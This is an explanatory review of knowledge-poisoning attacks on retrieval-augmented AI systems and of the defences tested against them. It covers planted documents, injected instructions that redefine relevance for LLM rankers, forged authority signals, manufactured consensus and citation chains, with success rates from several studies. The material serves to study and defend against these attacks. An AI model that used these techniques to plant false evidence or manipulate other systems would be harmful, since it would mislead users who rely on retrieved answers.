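Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, look only at the words that earned the document its rank. Their filter uses the retriever's gradient to find up to ten words that contribute most to the similarity score. It hides each one in turn and asks BERT, a small language model trained to fill gaps, how probable the hidden word is. The document's score P is the average of the five lowest probabilities. The filter discards the document if P falls below

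τ = λ · (average P of 1,000 sampled relevant documents), with λ = 0.1.

A word that an attacker inserted to raise a document's retrieval score is usually hard to guess from the surrounding text, even if the rest of the document reads well. Against PoisonedRAG, GMTP removed at least 99.9 percent of planted documents and cut attack success from 72.5–89.5 percent to 3.5–7.5 percent, depending on the benchmark. GMTP outperformed a perplexity filter most clearly on an attack that chooses more natural words, where it removed all of the planted documents and the perplexity filter removed 21 to 62 percent.

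The filter also discards some legitimate documents. Without any attack, it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality on MS MARCO from 0.171 to 0.132 in one set of tests and to 0.114 in the others. Answer accuracy on the same benchmark fell less, from 45.0 to 43.0 percent in the PoisonedRAG tests, also without an attack.

Kim and colleagues used the version of PoisonedRAG that swaps words using gradients, which leaves the traces GMTP looks for. A page that states in ordinary English that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1951 has no such traces. BERT would easily predict "bridge" and "opened", so the filter would probably keep the page.

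### How much of the question the attacker needs to know

Repeating the question works only if the attacker can predict it. In their stress test, Sung and colleagues varied how many of the question's words the attacker knew, leaving out very common words such as "the". They used two public collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (health). The table shows how often at least one of five planted documents reached the top ten with a retriever that combined keyword search and an older vector method.

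| Words known (chosen at random) | SciFact | SciFact, long questions | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50.7% | 39.5% | 84.8% |
| Four | 94.0% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 91.0% |

The health questions had only 2.5 usable words on average, so knowing two words often meant knowing the whole question. The long SciFact questions are a better test of partial knowledge. Four words were only about two fifths of such a question, yet they were nearly always enough. An attacker who expects someone to ask about the Ostrel Bridge already knows most of the important words in the question.

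The attack also pushes genuine documents down the list. The researchers tested this with planted documents that contained the full question followed by other text. They measured the effect with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. They also counted how often at least one relevant document was still in the top ten.

| Planted documents per question | nDCG, SciFact | Relevant document kept, SciFact | nDCG, NFCorpus | Relevant document kept, NFCorpus |
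|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | 66.3% | 0.267 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 64.7% | 0.230 | 60.7% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 59.3% | 0.186 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 54.7% | 0.160 | 55.1% |

Ranking quality fell much more than the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten. With five planted documents, most questions that had a relevant document there still had one, but it ranked lower. A reader model given all ten documents would often get both false and genuine ones, but if given only the top five, it could easily get nothing but planted text, as in Zou and colleagues' experiment. The neural retriever started out better, but its score on SciFact still fell from 0.713 to 0.271. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many answers would have been wrong.

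As a defense, Sung and colleagues tested a filter that discards any document containing at least a set share of the question's words, with rare words counting for more. With the threshold at 95 percent, it removed every document that repeated the full question. But it can also remove good answers, because good answers to short questions naturally contain all the question's words. Ranking quality without an attack fell only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but by about half on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134.

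An attacker can also repeat fewer words. Documents with four of the question's words still reached the top ten for 78.0 percent of SciFact questions at the same setting. Lowering the threshold to 40 percent reduced that to 5.3 percent but also cut clean ranking quality to 0.082, which made the retriever nearly useless. Reordering the results for variety didn't keep the planted documents out.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

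Pathmanathan and colleagues change how the retriever scores a document, so that a few inserted words count for less.

The defense RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of a document usually gets a vector similar to the whole document's. It cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every group of k fragments. The system searches once for each group and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. If the attacker's inserted words are in one fragment, averaging that fragment's vector with others weakens their effect.

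Suppose that a group is compromised only if at least two of its fragments contain inserted words. If n of the N fragments do, a sufficient condition for a single planted document to lose the vote is

C(N, k) − C(N−n, k) − n · C(N−n, k−1) < ½ · C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k fragments from N. With N = 5 and k = 3 there are ten groups. If two fragments contain inserted words, three groups are compromised and the honest documents win. If three do, seven groups are compromised and the guarantee no longer holds.

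RAGMask works on the documents that the retriever has already returned. It hides a few words at a time and deletes those whose absence makes the similarity score fall sharply, then reranks the documents by the remaining text. This takes more computation per question than RAGPart, but RAGPart has to store and search many vectors per document, ten in the example above. In tests with four retrievers, both methods reduced the retrieval of planted documents under every attack tried, including insertion of the plain question. RAGPart removed slightly more planted documents, and RAGMask kept slightly more useful ones.

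The tests favored the defences, however. The researchers made their planted documents by adding words to randomly chosen, irrelevant texts, so almost everything except the insertion was off the subject. Averaging or deletion therefore lowers the document's score. Every fragment of a false page about the Ostrel Bridge would be about the bridge, so the average would be just as close to the question. RAGMask has the further problem that hiding "the bridge opened in" also lowers the county register's score.

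### Rerankers that read the question and document together

A retriever computes each document's vector before receiving the question, whereas a cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, processes the question and document together, which helps it remove some planted documents. In Qian's tests of SilentRetrieval, a small cross-encoder reduced the rate at which planted documents reached the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 percent, and the attack's success rate from 57.5 to 46.8 percent. Adding keyword search to the retriever brought these rates down to 67.3 and 41.5 percent. A reranker with ten times as many parameters as the small one lowered the top-ten rate to 68.4 percent but took nearly three times as long.

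An adaptive attacker can recover part of this loss. When Qian included the small reranker's score in the attack's objective, the top-ten rate rose from 73.2 to 79.4 percent and the success rate rose to 51.2 percent, but each document took nearly three times as much computation. The attack was tuned to the same reranker that the defender used, and an outsider may not know which one that is. Hu and colleagues found that Confundo, without such tuning, still succeeded on 78 percent of questions after a larger cross-encoder reranked the documents. This is unsurprising, because the reranker was built to find relevant documents, and a false answer is highly relevant to the question.

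The reranker's internal state may be more useful for security than its score. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, trained a detector, CEG-RAG, on a cross-encoder's internal activations. The detector predicts whether a retrieved set contains planted text and which chunks are suspicious, and the system replaces those chunks before passing the set to the reader. It detected more than 85 percent of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4 percent of the planted chunks. Attack success fell by 88.74 percent on average across three benchmarks.

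Moradi and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as very low, but the rarer attacks are, the lower it needs to be. If, hypothetically, 10 of 10,000 questions were under attack, and the detector caught 85 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean sets, it would catch eight or nine attacks and interfere with about 100 questions that were not under attack. Because the system replaces chunks rather than refusing to answer, a false alarm might do little harm if other good documents are available, but it could remove the only correct source on an obscure subject. The results also cover only one kind of poisoning attack, and a detector trained to recognize traces of one attack may miss another.

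### Language models as rerankers

Some systems use a general language model as the reranker. The model can compare two documents at a time (pairwise), pick the best from a small set (setwise), or order a whole list (listwise). Because it reads the documents as text, their wording can influence the comparison itself.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, added a short passage to one product's description and had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rank it among others. A product ranked at random would have an average rank of 5.5. With the added text, the averages for four models and three product categories ranged from 2.36 to 5.33, so the effect ranged from large to almost none. The descriptions had perplexities between 11 and 29, so a perplexity filter would probably let them through.

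Earlier work on this kind of attack always placed the target product last in the input list. When Xing and colleagues shuffled the list, one of the earlier methods gave the product an average rank worse than 5.5 in all twelve cases. The method's apparent success may have come partly from the product's last position in the input.

Documents can also contain instructions to the ranker, which is a form of prompt injection. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two variants. One replaces the ranking task with a different task, and the other redefines relevance so that the altered document wins. The researchers inserted them into documents that the model had ranked lower or not selected. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added models. The table shows how often the altered document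 came first when the instruction redefined relevance, with the original result before the repeated one.

| Ranking model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8%, 8.0% | 61.7%, 83.8% | 28.6%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.1%, 95.4% | 96.7%, 96.3% | 97.6%, 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0%, 71.0% | 91.4%, 90.5% | 97.6%, 99.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100%, 100% | 99.98%, 99.98% | 99.9%, 99.8% |
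| Flan-T5-XL | not tested, 3.0% | not tested, 5.3% | not tested, no valid lists |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, probably because they are better at following instructions wherever they appear. One exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which was manipulated in 99.9 percent of pairwise comparisons when the instruction replaced the task, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

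Yin and colleagues also measured how the attacks affected a full ranking of 100 documents. Average nDCG across the models fell from 0.658 to 0.295, well below the 0.506 that keyword search achieved without a reranker. The researchers altered every irrelevant document among the 100, which requires knowing which documents are irrelevant and being able to edit them all. They acknowledge that a real attacker could rarely do this. The figure is therefore close to a worst case. The table's test of one altered document among two or four is closer to what an outsider could do.

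The Flan-T5 models mostly resisted the attacks. They are encoder-decoder models, which process the whole input in both directions before generating output, whereas the others process it from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps separate the ranking task from text inside a document. Alternatively, these older models may just be worse at following unexpected instructions. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, gave no protection.

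Flan-T5-XL resisted the attacks but did moderately worse on clean rankings, scoring 0.695 against 0.746 for the best model tested. It also couldn't produce valid lists with the standard listwise prompt. Under attack its score stayed between 0.691 and 0.714, while the best clean model fell to between 0.140 and 0.247. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a system that reranks documents from the open web. However, Flan-T5-XL wouldn't keep out the page that gives 1951 as the bridge's opening year, because that page contains no instructions to the ranker.

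## Why a sufficiency check can pass a false document

Suppose the reranker sends the reader two pages about the Ostrel Bridge, but not the county register. The planted page gives 1951 as the opening year, and the genuine page covers the bridge's length and designer but gives no date. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, these two pages are sufficient because they support a definite answer of the right kind. A rater that rates them sufficient has applied the definition correctly, but the user still gets the wrong year.

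If the planted page gave the date as 1934 instead of 1951, it would be true, but it would support an answer equally well. A rater that knows nothing else about the bridge has no reason to judge the two versions differently, so the check can detect missing evidence but not false evidence.

A rater might still reject a page with an implausible date, such as 2090 for the bridge. Because the rater is usually a language model, it may also have learned enough about a famous bridge in training to reject a believable but false date. An attacker can avoid both problems by choosing a believable value for an obscure subject. Systems also need documents most for obscure subjects, since the model learned so little about them in training.

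### Four checks on the same page

The table shows how each kind of check should respond, if it works as intended, when first the planted page and then the county register are added to the undated page.

| Check | Page without a date | Planted page added | County register added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance grader | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sufficiency rater | Fails | Passes | Fails, unless something settles the conflict |
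| Entailment model, given the draft answer "1951" | No support | Support | Support from one page, contradiction from another |
| Reader's self-rated confidence | Low | High | Lower, if the reader notices the conflict |

A relevance grader scores each page separately, so it never compares 1951 with 1934. The planted page is about the right bridge and event, which is all the grader measures.

A sufficiency rater reads the pages together and should fail the last set. This protects the user only if the retriever found the register and the reranker kept it. Even then, the forged notice of a corrected year could lead the rater to pass the set.

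Entailment models have the same dependence on what the retriever found. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, describe one of the fuller designs. A model compares the draft answer with every retrieved passage and estimates how strongly each one supports it, refutes it or does neither. A small classifier combines these estimates into a verdict of supported, refuted or insufficient. The system then computes

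s(q, a, E) = P(supported) − β · u(q, a, E)

where q is the question, a the draft answer and E the set of passages. The penalty u grows with conflict between the passages, gaps in what they cover and the classifier's own uncertainty, and β sets how much the penalty counts. *SURE-RAG* answers only if the verdict is "supported" and s reaches a threshold. With the first two pages about the bridge, one passage supports "1951" and the other is neutral, so no conflict adds to u. The register would raise u and might push s below the threshold, but it has to be in E first.

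Self-rated confidence depends mostly on how clearly the text answers the question. If the reader generated 20 answers from the two pages, nearly all of them would be "1951", because the text contains no other opening year. A method that measures confidence by agreement among the samples would score this answer highly.

### GRAB-RAG

Setiawan tested this argument in August 2026 with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG, in which a model gets the same question with each of four sets of five passages. In the supportive set, every passage contains the answer. In the degraded set, three passages contain it, and the other two lack it even though the retriever ranked them highly. In the missing set, all five are highly ranked passages that lack the answer. For the misleading set, Setiawan took a passage with the correct answer, replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's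 name, and added four passages that contain no answer.

The model should answer from the first two sets and abstain on the others. Any answer from the misleading set counts as a failure, even a correct one, because the benchmark measures whether the model detects bad evidence. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, and half from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on linking two passages. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the questions.

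Setiawan ran three models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), under five policies. The first is an instruction to answer from the passages, with no mention of abstaining. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information, and the third also has the model reason about sufficiency before deciding. The last two policies have the model answer a second time from memory. Under the conflict check, the model abstains if a confident answer from memory differs from the answer based on the passages. Under the entailment check, it abstains if any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

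| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | Correct answers lost* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning about sufficiency | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

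*Share of the questions answered correctly from supportive evidence under the instruction to abstain. That row is therefore zero by definition.

These are averages over the three models and two benchmarks. When told to abstain if the evidence was missing, no model answered more than 1 percent of such questions on either benchmark. Setiawan's introduction gives a looser limit of 3 percent. With the same instruction but misleading evidence, the models answered 41.6 percent of questions on average, and Llama answered 74.3 percent of the Natural Questions items. Of the answers given under this instruction, 63 percent repeated the planted name or value and only 3 percent were correct.

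Having the model reason first made little difference. This is expected, because a model that carefully considers whether the passages contain enough information will conclude that they do.

The conflict check did much better because it compares the passages with an outside source, the model's memory. But it also rejected half of the correct answers. Only 12.0 percent of the models' answers from memory were correct on the questions used for the misleading set, so a disagreement between memory and passage often meant that the memory was wrong. The check also treats differently worded versions of the same answer as a conflict. On HotpotQA, Phi declined to answer from memory 95 percent of the time, which left nothing to compare. The entailment check rejected fewer correct answers, but it failed when the model's memory and the altered passage gave the same wrong answer, since no passage then contradicted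 the memory.

Across all models and policies, the models abstained on 81.7 percent of misleading HotpotQA questions and 52.4 percent of misleading Natural Questions items. Setiawan attributes the difference to models detecting when a replaced name breaks the link between two facts. An audit of 200 replacements also found that 13 percent had put in the wrong kind of thing. An attacker who wrote a whole document would probably avoid both problems.

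### Larger models

All three GRAB-RAG models are small, and Setiawan ran them in compressed form, so the percentages may not carry over to the models that companies deploy. The nearest evidence on larger models comes from *Sufficient Context*. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarizes that paper as finding that small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when the context was sufficient, while large models answered instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. Greater ability seems to have improved the large models' use of evidence without making them much more willing to decline to answer.

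*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for six models on questions that have no answer. It groups the questions by whether the search results were negative or positive, where "positive" apparently means that they pointed towards an answer.

| Search results | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
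| Only positive | 18.0% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 19.6% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 56.7% | 57.1% | 41.3% | 36.0% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Mostly negative | 73.8% | 74.4% | 83.9% | 72.4% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| Only negative | 91.1% | 89.4% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 89.7% |

The percentages show how often the model correctly abstained. With only positive results, the largest models abstained about as rarely as the smallest. Nobody had planted anything here. The questions in each row may also differ in other ways, so the table can't prove that the search results caused the difference. Still, the pattern closely matches GRAB-RAG, since these models also abstain well when the text gives them a reason to and badly when it seems to contain an answer.

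### One document with a complete chain of evidence

The altered passages in GRAB-RAG were simple because only the answer changed. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that plants only one document per question, with the whole text written to be as convincing as possible.

The planted document has two main features. The first is a complete chain of evidence. The text mentions every person, place and event in the question and states how they are connected, ending at the false answer. One language model checks whether anything is missing and another revises the text until nothing is, which took an average of 1.3 rounds. The second is a set of authority signs, such as an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. These are meant to make the document appear newer and more reliable than what the model reading it learned in training.

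The researchers planted these documents among the ordinary texts of three benchmarks, used 100 questions from each, and gave the model the five highest-ranked documents. Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the attack success rate was 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions. These rates were 21.7 to 36.7 points higher than PoisonedRAG's when it was also limited to one planted document. The chain of evidence alone, without the authority signs, beat the earlier attacks by 10.2 to 18.8 points. The planted text also read more naturally than PoisonedRAG's, with an average perplexity of 33.4 against 69.9.

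GRAB-RAG's altered passages worked worst on HotpotQA, the benchmark where AuthChain worked best. The two studies used different models and scoring, but the contrast suggests that a multi-step question protects a system only against documents that get the steps wrong. A search agent that stops once it has matched every required fact, as Roh and Han's does, could find all its matches on a single planted page and never reach the genuine pages that each supply one step.

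Signs of authority matter especially for the sufficiency check, because an institution's name and a recent date, which anyone can type, can seem to settle a contradiction between sources.

The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any output that contained the false answer, even if it also contained the true one. They also measured the reader's output without first screening the documents with a separate sufficiency rater. However, the attack's judging step tests for much the same thing as such a rater, so the rater would probably not reject the finished document.

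### Confidence in a building-rules assistant

A system might still be safe if its confidence fell when it relied on planted text. A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested whether this happens in a setting where a wrong answer could injure someone. The system answered questions about official guidance on UK building regulations, such as how wide an escape stair must be. It ran on LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves passages and builds a graph of how the things they mention are related. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent commercial model, wrote the answers.

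The test had 150 questions, each tied to a specific provision. For every question the attack added five passages that looked like official provisions but contained a wrong value. The attack counted as successful on a question only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer gave the wrong value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. It succeeded on 33 questions, or 22 percent.

Zou and colleagues' 97 percent is much higher partly because their reader usually received only planted text. In this system, planted passages appeared alongside genuine ones and made up about 42 percent of the references in an answer. Even a single planted passage appeared among the references every time, so retrieval did not limit the attack. The strict definition of success also leaves out some of the damage, since the correct value was missing from about 60 percent of the answers to targeted questions,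 whether or not the attacker's value had replaced it.

It also misses answers that mislead even though they include the true value. In three further cases, He planted a fabricated notice announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and said that the amendment was in force. None counted as a success for the attacker, because they also quoted the genuine value, as the superseded one. An attacker would use the forged notice about the Ostrel Bridge to get the same kind of answer, with the true date, 1934, given as the old one and 1951 as the correction.

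The study measured confidence in two ways. In the first, an entailment model compared each sentence of an answer with the passages it cited. The planted passages in this test came from a different attack and made false claims about where a rule applies. Of the 115 wrong answers that passed the check, 110 cited a planted passage. The entailment model's average confidence was 0.74 on these and 0.64 on correct answers.

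The study also reports an AUROC of 0.21. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. At 0.21, raising the confidence threshold would have tended to remove correct answers before wrong ones. One likely reason is that an attacker writes a passage to support one statement plainly, while a genuine provision has exceptions and cross-references that make the match less exact.

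In the second measurement, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The attack targeted half of the questions in the poisoned version.

| | Answers rated 5 | Correct when rated 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted passages | 405 of 427 | 91.4% | 0.650 |
| Planted passages, all questions | 323 of 429 | 61.6% | 0.489 |
| Planted passages, targeted questions only | 134 | 11.9% | 0.188 |

On the targeted questions, an answer rated 5 was probably wrong. Answers with lower ratings were correct more often, perhaps because the model gave those ratings when it had detected disagreement among its sources. Users could not rely on the wording of the answers either. In a separate comparison, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 points but cut the share of answers phrased as firm requirements by only 4.3 points.

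These results come from one system, one model and a set of questions that one person wrote and scored, and the confidence figures for targeted questions are descriptive. The results are still consistent with the argument about the bridge, because the entailment model measured whether the passage supported the answer, and the passage did support it.

### When the genuine document is there too

If the retriever finds both the county register and the planted page, the check has a real chance of catching the contradiction, because both versions are in the text. Conflicts like this are common even without an attacker. Setiawan cites an earlier finding that about a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information.

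Models handle insufficient or conflicting evidence poorly. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026) grades evidence on five levels instead of two, including partial support from which a reader could still infer an answer. Mohammadi reports that Zhang and Wu found models answered too often when the evidence conflicted. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that in the second round of AVeriTeC, a competition in checking real claims, no system scored above 0.1 on the claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

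The order of two conflicting documents can determine which one a model follows. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models on health questions, with one correct and one incorrect document for each. Reversing the order of the documents lowered every model's accuracy and changed between 11.4 and 25.2 percent of the answers. A model that weighed the documents on their merits would have given the same answer both times.

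Having the genuine document is still far better than not having it. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, from the University of Waterloo, found that false documents written from scratch could push accuracy on health questions close to zero, and that including a single helpful document among them restored much of the lost accuracy. The models resisted false documents better on COVID-19 questions than on general health questions, possibly because they had learned more about COVID-19 in training.

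*ConflictScore* (2026) points out that the usual measures of faithfulness test whether some evidence supports an answer, so an answer can score well even when other retrieved documents contradict it. In the bridge example, these measures would accept "1951" as supported even with the register in the same set. *ConflictScore* instead checks each claim for disagreement within the evidence. When a model rewrote its answers after being shown the conflicts, the answers became more truthful on a standard benchmark.

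### Hearsay that becomes a fact

So far the planted page has stated its claim outright, but some systems turn a much weaker claim into a firm one themselves. AI agents often keep a memory between sessions, and commercial memory products condense conversations into short facts for it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that this step removes expressions of doubt. In every test, two products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote a casual remark that a colleague had become an administrator as a plain statement of fact, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

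Kwon tested which part of the change mattered by giving five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B, the same false claim in different wordings. The models had to decide whether to grant access to someone called Alice.

| How the memory worded the claim | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% for every model |
| Credited to an official record (forged) | 81% for every model |
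| Credited to an unnamed user | 47–81% |
| "Probably" | 0–40% |
| Rumor | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The test's mix of requests determined the 81 percent figure, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen elsewhere. Comparing the rows is more useful, and shows that the models' responses depended heavily on how certain the wording was and hardly at all on who had supplied the claim. But most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

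The same harm can occur without an attacker. When Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory products had no access to, both products kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69 to 75 percent of requests.

An evidence check that runs after the memory step may not see how weak the original support was. A forum comment that someone once heard the Ostrel Bridge opened in the early fifties is weak support for any year, and a careful rater might fail it. If the memory holds only "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1951", the rater no longer sees the vague, second-hand wording, the only feature that could have led it to doubt the claim. Models also overstate some claims in this way when they write answers. After Mohammadi told them to keep to the reference material, most of the remaining errors were of this kind, such as turning "most programmes require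 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5.

Keeping the original wording would prevent the accidental cases, but an attacker can write confidently from the start. Labelling the memory as unverified helped only some of the time, and when the agent was told to distrust the memory, it referred every request to a human, including the legitimate ones. The agent decided correctly only when it could also consult a staff directory. Three models then granted no requests wrongly and referred none unnecessarily. The directory was accurate by design, so the test does not show what would happen if an attacker had altered it too.

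### What a passed check is worth

None of this makes sufficiency checks useless. Most wrong answers in ordinary use don't come from an attacker, and the checks catch a common cause of them. GRAB-RAG's models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. In He's study, answers that passed the entailment check were correct 81.4 percent of the time, and among those that cited no planted passage, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.81. (As a defence it was much less useful, because it also withheld most correct answers.)

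The same sufficiency check can be very useful in one situation and of little use in another. In this invented example, the check passes 90 percent of the document sets that support some answer, true or false, and 10 percent of those that support none. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions that nobody has attacked and 1,000 that an attacker has targeted.

| Retrieved documents support | No attack: before, after the check | Attack: before, after the check |
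|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 700, 630 | 300, 270 |
| A wrong answer | 50, 45 | 600, 540 |
| No answer | 250, 25 | 100, 10 |
| Share supporting the correct answer | 70%, 90% | 30%, 33% |

Without an attack, the check raises the share of sets that support the correct answer from 70 to 90 percent, by removing nearly all the sets with no answer. Under attack it has few such sets to remove. In both cases the ratio of correct to wrong stays the same, at 14 to 1 and 1 to 2, because

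correct : wrong after the check = (correct : wrong before) × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

and the last fraction is 1 for a check that treats true and false support alike. A check that noticed contradictions would push the fraction above 1 whenever the genuine document was also present. The building-rules study suggests that it can fall below 1 as well, if the system demands high confidence and the planted text supports its claim more plainly than the genuine text does.

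An average score on clean test questions doesn't show whether an attacker has targeted a particular question. The same system can receive targeted and untargeted questions on the same day. Based on the figures in He's self-rating test, about 97 percent of the answers rated 5 were correct when nobody had targeted the question, compared with 11.9 percent when someone had.

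## How several planted documents imitate independent agreement

An AI system might check a page about the Ostrel Bridge against a second source, but an attacker can plant that source too. Manufactured consensus is a set of documents that seem to agree independently but come from one attacker. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from March 2026 in which a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

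### Why agreement counts as evidence

Agreement is strong evidence when the sources reached their claims separately. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1934 or 1951, both years are equally likely at the start, and any honest source gives the right year 80 percent of the time. A source is then four times as likely to give 1951 if that year is true as if it is false. For n sources that make their mistakes independently and all give 1951,

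odds of 1951 after = odds of 1951 before × 4ⁿ

Three such sources move the odds from 1:1 to 64:1, a probability of 98.5 percent. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4:1, or 80 percent. If an attacker wrote all three pages, the odds stay at 1:1, because the attacker would have written 1951 whichever year was true. The pages could have the same text in all three cases.

The weight of agreement among documents therefore depends on the number of evidence roots, the original observations or records from which the documents derive. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) counts roots separately from publishers, so three publishers repeating one assertion have a single root. Medical reviewers follow the same principle when they link several reports of one trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models often give such reports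 too much credit.

Several evidence checks also reward agreement. SURE-RAG's conflict penalty and the variation among the reader's sampled answers both stay low if every retrieved page gives 1951. If the county register is also retrieved, the system may treat the three-to-one majority as a reason to prefer the false year.

Merely stating that sources agree can influence a model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied its source. Credible-sounding sources, such as an expert, a textbook or "multiple independent sources", changed far more answers than the user's own opinion did. The models also followed a source more often when the sentence gave it a better record of past accuracy,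 although they could not check that record.

Making a model more stubborn is only a partial solution. In a further test, half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. Opus 5, which was harder to mislead, was also harder to correct. It adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of those from credible sources, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them follow credible sources less.

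### Copies, outlets and wording

An attacker can fake the number of sources, their variety, and citations between them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the effects of number and variety separately by giving four models 80 false claims in reports from invented news outlets. The claims were about invented people, so the models had no relevant memory to rely on. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

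| What the model received | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
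| Three wordings, three outlets, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models responded to different features of the planted documents. Llama accepted a repeated claim only when the copies carried different outlets' names. Phi-4 responded to both repetition and different outlet names, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded mainly to varied wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim from a single report. Llama and Phi-4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

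Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every copied claim when a note revealed the common source, but it still accepted 36 percent of the reworded ones. The researchers could write an accurate note because they knew where the reports came from, but a real system would first have to find that out.

Boots found much less effect from extra publishers. An agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model, received three reports of an unsupported claim. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 75.0 percent of cases when one publisher had issued all three, and in 78.3 percent when several publishers had repeated the same source. The difference could be due to chance. On one of the two tasks, the agent also made the mistake every time in both conditions, so extra publishers couldn't have raised the error rate there. The result is therefore weak evidence that publisher count doesn't matter, and it doesn't show that the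 agent could resist false agreement.

### SearchGEO

Planted pages can also cite one another. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this with SearchGEO, a simulated web search for AI agents. They wrote 44 requests for recommendations, split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents received up to ten saved results from real Google searches, with planted pages replacing the first result or the first three. The planted pages promoted an invented product or service, and an attack succeeded if the final answer recommended it, even with a caveat.

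There were five attack modes, one of which had two versions.

| Attack mode | What the attacker fakes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Page text that human visitors can't see, written as a command or as a factual claim | 0.3% (command), 2.4% (claim) |
| Misleading snippet | The summary in the search results, while the page itself is neutral | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% |
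| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different types that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An authority's page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Each of 13 models ran 308 cases, 264 with an attack and 44 without. No model recommended the invented product in any of the 572 runs without an attack.

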